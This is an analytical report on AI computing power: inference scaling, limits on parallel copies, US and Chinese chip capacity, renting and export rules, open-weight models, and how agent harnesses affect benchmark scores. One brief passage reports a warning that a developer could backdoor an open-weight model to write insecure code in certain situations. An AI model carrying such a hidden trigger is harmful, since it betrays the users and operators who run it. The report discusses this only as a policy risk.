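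Eight months later, Ord published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It keeps the argument about copies and adds that they could equally be seen as slower rather than fewer, since a hundred times fewer copies do the same amount of work in a day as the original number running a hundred times slower. It also gives more weight to the limits of extra inference, since gains often level off after a few powers of ten. A follower may therefore be unable to reach parity by adding inference compute.

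The report also softens two related claims. The essay argued that heavy inference makes stolen models and open-weight models less valuable, since whoever has the model still needs the chips to run it. The report says "somewhat" less valuable, because the number of copies hardly matters to a group that wants only a few answers, such as how to obtain a chemical weapon, and can spend heavily on each one.

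Developers can also regain the lost copies by letting a model think for a long time, then training a new model to give the same answers directly. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved through many rounds of this, and eventually played at about the level of a human professional without searching ahead, though far below its strength with search. Ord observed in October 2025 that no company had visibly made repeated rounds work for language models. But other ways of making inference cheaper also let developers run more copies. If the cost of a given ability keeps falling by a factor of 13 each year, a hundredfold loss of copies would be reversed in less than two years. Ord's argument is therefore strongest in the months after a model first reaches a new ability.

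### Whether ten times the copies means ten times the power

For some work, such as answering customers' questions, ten times as many copies can produce ten times the output. Research is different, because repeating a discovery adds little. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that most economic models of automated research leave this out. In these models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

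Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots: however many engineers join, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test each improvement before they can plan the next. Computer scientists express this limit as Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n copies divide the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

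If 10 percent of a job must be done in sequence and the rest can be split evenly among copies, ten copies finish the job 5.3 times as fast as one copy, and 100 copies finish it 9.2 times as fast. No number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast.

Faster copies help with sequential work in a way that more copies don't. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company would run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its compute. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed, but would finish a long chain of dependent steps far sooner. Extra chips don't add much speed, however. In Epoch's formula for the GB200 rack, reducing the batch from 869 users to 100 makes each copy only 1.4 times as fast and lowers the rack's output by five-sixths.

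Copies also have to avoid repeating one another's work. This is easier for AI systems than for people, because new copies can start with all the information the others have and can share code and results without training or meetings. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. Trammell argues that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

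AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula from economics in which neither can fully replace the other. With the setting it discusses, unlimited AI researchers on a fixed amount of compute would speed up progress by at most about 30 times. Giving the two inputs equal weight produces roughly that ceiling:

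speed-up = (0.5 + 0.5 × n^−0.2)^−5

With ten times the researchers (n = 10), progress is only 2.8 times as fast. But a developer with ten times the chips can also run ten times the experiments, and under this formula, increasing both tenfold gives ten times the progress. The factor of 2.8 applies to a follower that reduces the compute each copy needs but still has few chips for experiments.

Human review also limits how much extra copies add to useful output. Suppose a company's agents finish 1,000 pieces of work a day and its staff can check 2,000. Ten times the copies would finish 10,000, but staff could still check only 2,000, so useful output would only double. Automatic checks ease this limit for computer-checked proofs and some software. For reports, plans and designs, a developer needs many more reviewers or much more trustworthy models to make full use of ten times the copies.

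Nobody knows how large these losses are in practice. McFadyen and colleagues tested longer work on single tasks, not larger teams. Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied how much research can run in parallel. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone runs this test, a reasonable assumption is that ten times the copies produce close to ten times the output on separate, easily checked tasks, and considerably less than that on research.

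### When one better model beats many worse ones

More copies can partly make up for a weaker model. If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack described earlier in 1 of 10 attempts, and the best American model completed it in 7. If these are the true success rates, Kimi K3 would need 12 attempts to match the American model's chance of succeeding in one. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would struggle to run that many attempts on a large scale.

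Twelve is also an optimistic figure. Copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons, so their attempts are not fully independent. In a real attack, the first failures might alert the defenders. Where a model's chance of success is zero, as Kimi K3's seems to be for the most severe attacks on ExploitBench, the formula gives zero for any number of copies.

Someone also has to recognize the successful attempt. It is easy to pick out a program that passes its tests but harder to pick out the best of a hundred research plans. Epoch's November tests showed that models are still poor at judging which plan is best. A person therefore has to read them all, so a hundred plans from a weaker model may be worth less than one from a stronger model.

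On easy work, a developer whose model is weaker but needs less compute can have the advantage, because it can run more copies on the same chips. Li and Bye estimate that the chips that could run 33 to 171 million agents on the best models could run about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 11 to 58 times as many. Where the weaker model's work is good enough, the extra copies matter far more than a few points on a benchmark index. But a leading developer can also use a model that needs less compute for routine work and keep its best one for tasks that need it.

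## Who has the inference compute: owning, renting and open weights

The leading American developers have roughly similar amounts of computing capacity, while Chinese developers have several times less. The size of the gap depends on what one counts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, some Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model.

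### What five American developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five developers were using for research, training and inference combined in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has since bought.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
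| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

By these medians, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much capacity as Anthropic, a meaningful advantage but much smaller than the tenfold gap considered earlier. The three American leaders therefore had fairly similar capacity as well as near-equal scores.

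The estimate for OpenAI is the most direct, because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows how to convert power into chips. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and does 2.53 times as much arithmetic. With roughly three of the older chips for every two of the newer ones, the conversion is:

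(1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53) / (1.48 × 1,453 + 1 × 2,090) ≈ 0.000945 H100-equivalents per watt

That is 945 per megawatt, or 1.8 million for 1.9 gigawatts. Accounting for even older chips and making several smaller corrections lowers the estimate to 1.74 million. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million.

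The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its rival look small. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending, at 42 percent of OpenAI's, suggests an even larger gap than the memo, which gives Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have paid less per chip, since it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google, or it may have added most of its capacity late in the year.

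Epoch AI had to guess how much of Google's and Meta's computing capacity goes to their AI laboratories. It estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, had 3.4 million of them running and gave Google DeepMind 46 percent of those, though the share could be from a third to two-thirds. Meta uses perhaps half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two well-documented data centers near Memphis, though Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 635,000 instead of 615,000.

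### How much of it runs models for users

In 2025, OpenAI split its 1.74 million H100-equivalents about evenly between research and inference. The roughly 870,000 for inference were almost twice the 480,000 used in the earlier estimate of 7 million worker-equivalents. Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training that year, which left fewer than 600,000 H100-equivalents for inference. If the two companies' models needed the same compute per task, OpenAI could have run at least 1.5 times as many copies for users as Anthropic.

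A developer can move chips from research to customers when demand is high, and back again when it wants to train a new model. The current division shows how many copies it runs now, but if it stopped everything else, it could run as many as its total compute allows.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers, on chips that OpenAI can't reassign. The capacity it uses for this is at most about a quarter of OpenAI's. OpenAI received 20 percent of the revenue until the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and now receives none. The copies Microsoft runs add much more to its own power and its customers' than to OpenAI's.

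The December 2025 figures are also a year old. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic was probably growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If those forecasts were right, Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI in compute capacity as well as in benchmark scores.

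### Six to one or ten to one

The most detailed comparison with China is *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It projects 1.37 million B300-equivalents for the top five American developers and 130,000 for the top five Chinese ones, a ratio of about 10 to 1, with an interval from 6 to 18. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip that does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the American figure equals about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's medians for the five American developers already added up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The two studies evidently differ in what they include, so the ratio is more useful than the totals.

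The same study's ratio falls to 6.2 to 1 when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model writes, so the lower ratio may be the better guide to how much text each side can produce, while 10 to 1 is closer for reading long prompts. Export policy may explain part of the difference. Heim noted in a RAND commentary that China kept receiving chips well suited to running models until shortly before May 2025.

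Pilz and Khan argue for export controls, and a large American lead in chips helps their case. Other estimates are mostly lower, though they don't measure the same thing. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) compares both countries and individual developers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the chips installed in the United States with all the capacity available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. Heim writes that the United States has a tenfold advantage, but the accompanying chart shows it with 77 percent of capacity and China with 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4.

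| Estimate | What it compares | American capacity for each unit of Chinese capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan | Top five developers, by arithmetic speed | 10 |
| Pilz and Khan | Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 |
| Parrack | Countries | 9 |
| Parrack | One leading developer on each side | 3.5 |
| Freedom Frequency | Countries | 7 |
| Rhodium Group | Chips in the United States, capacity available to Chinese firms | 6 |
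| RAND's chart | Countries | 6.4 |

Honest counts of each country's chips can differ so much because some chips are rented. The research firm SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle, and the two have a large cluster of chips in Southeast Asia. A count by location would assign these chips to Southeast Asia, a count by ownership to the United States, and a count by use to China.

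A modest amount of renting can change the ratio a lot. Suppose American firms own 90 chips and Chinese firms own 10, a ratio of 9 to 1. If the Chinese firms rent 5 of the American chips, American firms use 85 and Chinese firms use 15, a ratio of 5.7 to 1.

Counting only chips that Chinese companies own gives a very low figure for China. The newsletter issue *Weekly* quotes an Epoch AI estimate of 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity abroad. OpenAI alone was using 50 percent more. But OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it uses, so counting owned chips is a poor way to compare developers.

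Parrack's ratio of 3.5 for single developers is a useful corrective to the national figures, because the United States has several leading developers and none of them can use all the country's chips. Parrack estimates that this advantage would make research about 1.9 times as fast, since research can't be divided up perfectly. For deployment, Parrack uses the national ratio and expects about nine times as many AI workers.

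Parrack also suggests that the deployment gap could grow to 17 to 1. If China has 1 unit of capacity, the United States has 9, and each uses half a unit for research, China has 0.5 units left for deployment and the United States has 8.5. But this assumes that American developers put an unusually small share of their capacity into research. If they also put in half, as OpenAI did in 2025, the ratio returns to 9 to 1.

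Capacity in use is the best measure of how many copies each side can run today, and a reasonable estimate is that the United States has 6 to 10 times as much. Ownership and location matter more in a crisis, when an owner or a government might take the chips back.

### What a cloud supplier can do to a developer

OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specializes in AI data centers. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025. A contract commits the supplier to provide capacity for a fixed term, typically five years according to SemiAnalysis. The supplier has more power when the contract ends or the developer needs more chips, because it can then raise the price, sell to a competitor or keep the chips for its own models.

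Two Amazon campuses probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Amazon withheld them, Anthropic could run only about half as many copies of its models, though the models' benchmark scores would not change.

Doing so would also hurt Amazon. Anthropic may have been using over half of the capacity Amazon had built with its Trainium2 chip, and few other customers could take over so much at once. Amazon has more leverage in a shortage, when it could easily resell the capacity and Anthropic would struggle to replace it, than in a glut, when Anthropic could find other suppliers and Amazon would have idle chips.

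Prices in 2026 suggest a shortage of AI chips. Epoch AI reported in May that their hourly price had risen about 30 percent that year. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. If these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and Google will pay roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI estimates that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 on long contracts in 2025. A shorter contract or faster delivery could explain some of the difference, but probably not a price three times as high.

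Google's deal also shows that competitors now supply one another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, and part of the second, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone increased Anthropic's capacity by almost a quarter from its level at the end of 2025. Without Colossus 1, SpaceXAI was left with about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Google also rents chips to Anthropic that DeepMind then can't use.

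These deals are some evidence that owners of compute won't withhold it from rivals. SpaceX evidently preferred $15 billion a year to running more copies of its own model. But the choice is still SpaceX's, and it might decide differently if its model improved or if the extra copies became worth more than the rent.

An owner also has a reserve that a renter lacks. DeepMind and OpenAI used similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, but DeepMind's parent company, Google, was running more than twice as much as DeepMind used. Google could let cloud contracts expire and give DeepMind the chips, while OpenAI would have to persuade another company to sell it more compute.

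### What a government can do to a renter

Chinese developers that rent American chips depend on the American government as well as on their suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires an American license to use advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing capacity to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned operators.

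A license requirement is not quite a ban, and its effect depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group modeled two policies. If the American government lets Chinese firms keep renting through large American cloud companies, the United States has 7 times their capacity in 2027. If it strictly enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip, the United States has 12 times their capacity. Assuming the same American capacity in both cases, strict enforcement would reduce Chinese firms' compute by about 40 percent. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is between the two.

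Chinese developers were already short of capacity. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from November that DeepSeek had begun limiting free users. It cut off long conversations, which need more compute, and users noticed daily caps and limits on message length. The reports show that a developer with a competitive model could not serve everyone who wanted to use it, though they don't show that the new rule caused the limits.

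Even without export controls, Chinese developers would probably have fewer chips than American ones because they have less money to spend. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

### A follower's model on other people's chips

DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so users can get the models from other companies. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Many of these companies run Chinese models on American chips in American-owned data centers. The November rule does not restrict this business, because the customer for the chips is not a Chinese company.

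A developer with few chips can therefore have many copies of its model running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The five American developers were using 6.1 million of them, and the other 10 million or so were more than eight times what Chinese companies owned. Much of that capacity is used for other work, such as recommending videos, but some could run a Chinese open-weight model if customers wanted one.

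Most of the power from those copies goes to the companies that run them and to their customers. When Amazon hosts DeepSeek's model, it sets the price, decides who may use the model and can turn it off. Amazon can also run the model for its own purposes without asking DeepSeek.

If the best Chinese model were as good as the best American one and China published its weights, the United States could run 6 to 10 times as many copies of it as China could. Open weights remove differences in model quality between countries, so differences in the number of chips matter more. But they spread power within a country, because a company without its own model can compete with OpenAI if it has chips. A small country with a few thousand chips also gains more from an open-weight model than from a closed one that a foreign company can withdraw.

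Bresnick argues that use of Chinese models abroad still increases China's soft power and brings its developers revenue. The chairmen behind a House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report describe open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They compare it to the spread of cheap network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers later had to remove at great public expense.

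The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer does, and can often switch models more easily than a carrier can replace its antennas. But a downloaded model soon falls behind, and its users then need the next version. If they have built their products around one developer's models, that developer could start charging or stop publishing. According to the committee's report, charging has already begun.

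The report also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. If a developer could hide such behavior in a model, for example by training it to write insecure code in certain situations, the developer would have some influence over every copy without owning any chips. That would be an important exception to the rule that power goes to whoever hosts the model.

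## How much agent harnesses add to a model

A language model only reads and writes text, so it can't open a file or run a program by itself. For such tasks, whoever runs the model, whether its developer or a cloud company, needs a harness as well as chips. A harness, or scaffold, is software that gives the model tools, manages what it reads, and controls when it retries or stops. An agent is a model together with its harness.

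Estimates of the harness's effect range from almost nothing to 48 percentage points on one test. The best-controlled studies suggest that swapping one good harness for another usually changes the cost much more than the share of tasks the agent completes. But a bad harness, or one that doesn't suit the model, can ruin a good model's results.

### One task, step by step

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into six parts, which handle what the model sees, what stays in its context, the order of steps, actions, stored results and checks. An agent fixing a fault in a company's billing software, for example, would use all six.

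The harness first builds the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the company's request. If it leaves out a relevant rule, such as how the company calculates refunds, the model may mistake something correct for an error and change it. But long instructions are expensive because the harness sends them again at every step. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this opening text at about 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source harness.

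mini-SWE-agent's only tool is a command line, while the other two add separate tools for searching and editing files. More tools can make an agent worse, since the model has more ways to choose badly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a case from the software company Vercel, where an agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent after engineers cut its tools from 15 to two.

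When the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output. Small technical details of this setup can make the agent fail a task. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that two harnesses gave agents a different version of Node than the grader used. Node is a program that runs JavaScript. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with the wrong version, the grading program crashed, and the attempt counted as a failure.

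After a hundred steps, the record of commands and outputs may no longer fit in the model's context. A harness can delete the oldest part or have the model summarize it, which engineers call compaction. mini-SWE-agent does neither. In one set of 45 hard repairs with the Chinese model Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its attempts ended because the context overflowed, compared with at most one in each of the two harnesses with compaction. The model also failed most of those 11 tasks in the other harnesses, so preventing the overflows would probably not have changed most of the results.

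A good harness also makes the model check its work. In Dan and colleagues' data, attempts that tested the program after the last edit had roughly double the odds of success, though attempts that get as far as a final test may already have been going well.

Finally, the harness determines whether an attempt continues. Model providers limit the length of a single response, so a long answer can be cut off. Claude Code then prompts the model to go on, but OpenCode doesn't. When OpenCode ran Qwen3.8-27B on 447 easier repairs, 34 attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed. Continuing too long also wastes tokens. Dan and colleagues found that the typical failed attempt used 1.6 to 2 times as many output tokens as the typical successful one.

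### Evidence for large effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that when models are about equally able, the harness often matters more than the model. In one of their examples, an automated method for improving harnesses raised GPT-5.4's score on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of the 50 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified Mini with SWE-Agent, a harness designed for such repairs, but 34 percent with a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score was also lower with the general-purpose harness, at 12 percent instead of 46, and the score of OpenAI's smaller o4-mini was nearly 48 points lower.

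They also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three harnesses on 100 repairs, twice each. Changing the harness moved one model's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Changing the model within a harness moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points.

However, this design makes a large harness effect likely, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models that were nearly tied on a leaderboard, and their weakest harness had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten old results. Between the two better harnesses, the gaps shrink to 9, 5 and 1.5 points. The experiment is good evidence that a developer needs a competent harness, but weaker evidence that harnesses cause large differences between leading developers, who all have competent ones.

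In a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, *How good is your harness?* finds that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

### Evidence for small effects

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. The table gives the percentage solved.

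| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The task explained 32 percent of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7 percent and the harness 0.3 percent. Most of the rest was variation between individual attempts.

These figures make both the model and the harness look less important than they were. Averaged over the harnesses, the three models solved 96.2, 97.1 and 88.5 percent of tasks, with an overall mean of 93.9. The variance between models is therefore about

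((96.2 − 93.9)² + (97.1 − 93.9)² + (88.5 − 93.9)²) / 3 ≈ 15

An attempt that succeeds 93.9 percent of the time has a variance of 93.9 × 6.1 ≈ 573, and 15 is 2.6 percent of that, close to the published share. The 8.5-point gap between the best and worst models therefore accounts for less than 3 percent of the variance. The harness averages run from 92.2 to 95.2 percent, a gap of 3 points. In points, the model mattered about three times as much as the harness, not nine times. Two of the models also solved nearly everything, so a better harness could improve their results only slightly.

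Liu and Han provide the most informative comparison, because they repeated many runs without changing anything. They tested seven models in each of three harnesses on the 45 hard repairs. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same agent. Switching models changed 26 percent. On the easier repairs, where they tested four of the models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

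Harnesses differed much more in cost than in success rate. The Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8 percent more per attempt than the cheapest. A minimal harness isn't always the cheapest. Mini-SWE-agent had the shortest instructions but used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

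Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found an even larger difference in token use. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, and only the largest of those gaps was clearly more than chance. Token use may matter more than success rate for a developer short of chips, since it can run more copies of its model with a harness that uses fewer tokens.

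### Why the studies disagree

Some studies compare a well-fitted harness with one that barely works on the test. Liu and Han describe an experiment in which the same model and harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. Poor fit is also the most likely reason for the 34-point gaps between a general-purpose harness and a specialized one on the 50 software repairs.

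Chance explains many of the smaller gaps. Ten identical runs on a popular software test can differ by up to 6 points, according to earlier research that Liu and Han cite. They calculate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Even on the larger set, a single run can be misleading. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on that set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another, but in the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points. On its own, the second run would have seemed to show a real effect. But a 34-point gap on 50 tasks is a difference of 17 tasks, which is too large to attribute to chance.

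Harnesses also suit some models and not others. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 scientific research tasks. It ran four models in both Claude Code and OpenAI's harness, Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex and Kimi K3 scored 6.6 higher, but Seed2.1 Pro scored 5.6 lower and Gemini 3.5 Flash 15.5 lower. The average difference is almost zero, which hides the large effect of the harness on at least two of the models. The best Anthropic and OpenAI models, each in its own company's harness, tied at about 57 out of 100.

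Agent leaderboards rank combinations of model and harness more reliably than they rank models alone. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well the rankings on 22 agent benchmarks would hold up under new conditions, with 1 meaning a perfectly reliable ranking. Rankings of combinations scored 0.94 to 0.99 for new tasks, while rankings of models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84 for new tasks and new harnesses. More tasks would raise the scores for models alone by at most about 0.10, because the main problem is that testers try each model in too few harnesses.

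Measuring the model and harness together is the right way to judge present power, since customers use agents, not bare models. A forecast also needs the model's own score. A follower with an excellent model in a poor harness might catch up as soon as its engineers fix the harness, while one that has tied the leader through clever engineering around a weaker model could fall behind when the leader copies the engineering.

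### GPT-6.2 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can matter even to one of the best models. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goals, and the score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. The model scored 100 percent in November 2026, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it needed a special setup. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3 percent, according to Mowshowitz's review.

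ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, now tests models in two ways. The standard harness has the same minimal interface for every developer, and the model has to write down whatever it wants to keep for later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction when the record gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the previous Astra model at different levels of reasoning effort, in percent:

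| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the adapter, the model scored 34 points higher at no reasoning effort than it did with the standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same comparison. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 without it.

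OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why these features matter. Engineers watched the older GPT-5.6 Sol play and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the model's output to a sixth of what it had been.

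OpenAI has an interest in the higher score. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable, but the adapted score is the better guide to power because OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products and serious customers have no reason to turn them off.

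The choice of harness can change which developer seems to be ahead. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard harness, almost nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra. But on ARC Prize's results page, which lists one score per model, Astra leads with 100 percent to Fable's 97.7 percent. Fable's 97.7 percent presumably also comes from an adapted setup.

The model still contributed more to the score than the harness did. With a harness that kept its reasoning and summarized old material, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6 percent in September with the same two features. The first score is from the public games and the second is from a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. GPT-5.6 Sol had done worse on that second set, so the difference probably understates the improvement. The harness let both models use abilities they already had, and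 GPT-6 Astra had many more of them.

### How easily rivals can copy a harness

Outsiders soon built better harnesses for these games than OpenAI had. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games make the point:

- 13.3 percent with the official harness
- 38.3 percent with OpenAI's two settings
- 73.7 percent with a harness by the developer Jeremy Berman
- 95.4 percent with Schema, a harness from a small research team

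Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. The last figure is somewhat inflated. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* explains that the team took the games that scored below 80, reran them at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Berman and the Schema team also let the model run code, which OpenAI did not. Still, neither needed access to the model's parameters to improve on the developer's own result.

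Berman's harness is also very simple, consisting of Claude Code, a command for making moves and a log of what has happened so far, with no instructions specific to the games. 新智元 reports in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 scored 96.2 percent with it. The model wrote 269 programs along the way, including search tools and working simulations of the games. If models can build their own tools as they go, elaborate harnesses written by engineers should become less valuable. Berman has published the code, so any rival can use it.

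This kind of sharing is common. ARC Prize awards money for open-source solutions. It says that Tufa Labs, which won its first 2026 milestone prize, used a small open model that wrote and ran code much as an earlier published harness did. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6 percent, according to Faisal, using a solution that anyone can download and run offline. By comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has scored no more than 5.8 percent on ARC Prize's own tests. The winning result shows how much a harness can improve a small model's performance on a narrow task, but not that it can make the model generally strong, because the entry was built for these particular games.

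Leading developers' own harnesses give them even less of an advantage on ordinary software work. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hard repairs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier repairs, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which could be due to chance. Replacing Claude Code with a year-old release changed the older Opus 5's result by at most one task out of 45. A year of work by Anthropic's engineers did not detectably improve success on these tasks, though it may have made the product faster or more pleasant to use.

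### What could make the advantage last

A developer could train its model and harness together, so that the model learns to use particular tools and the harness compensates for the model's weaknesses. A rival that copied the harness would still lack the matching model. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, which helps explain why they did so badly when the official ARC-AGI-3 harness removed it. Guo and colleagues expect developers to use records of past tasks to update models and harnesses together, which could widen the gap between matched and unmatched pairs.

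So far, though, joint training seems to have made leading models depend more on certain harness features than on one company's harness. Claude works as well in two open-source harnesses as in Anthropic's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard repairs in DeepSeek's own harness and 19 to 23 in the other three. A follower can also train its next model with its own harness, so the advantage from joint training should last about as long as it takes to train a model.

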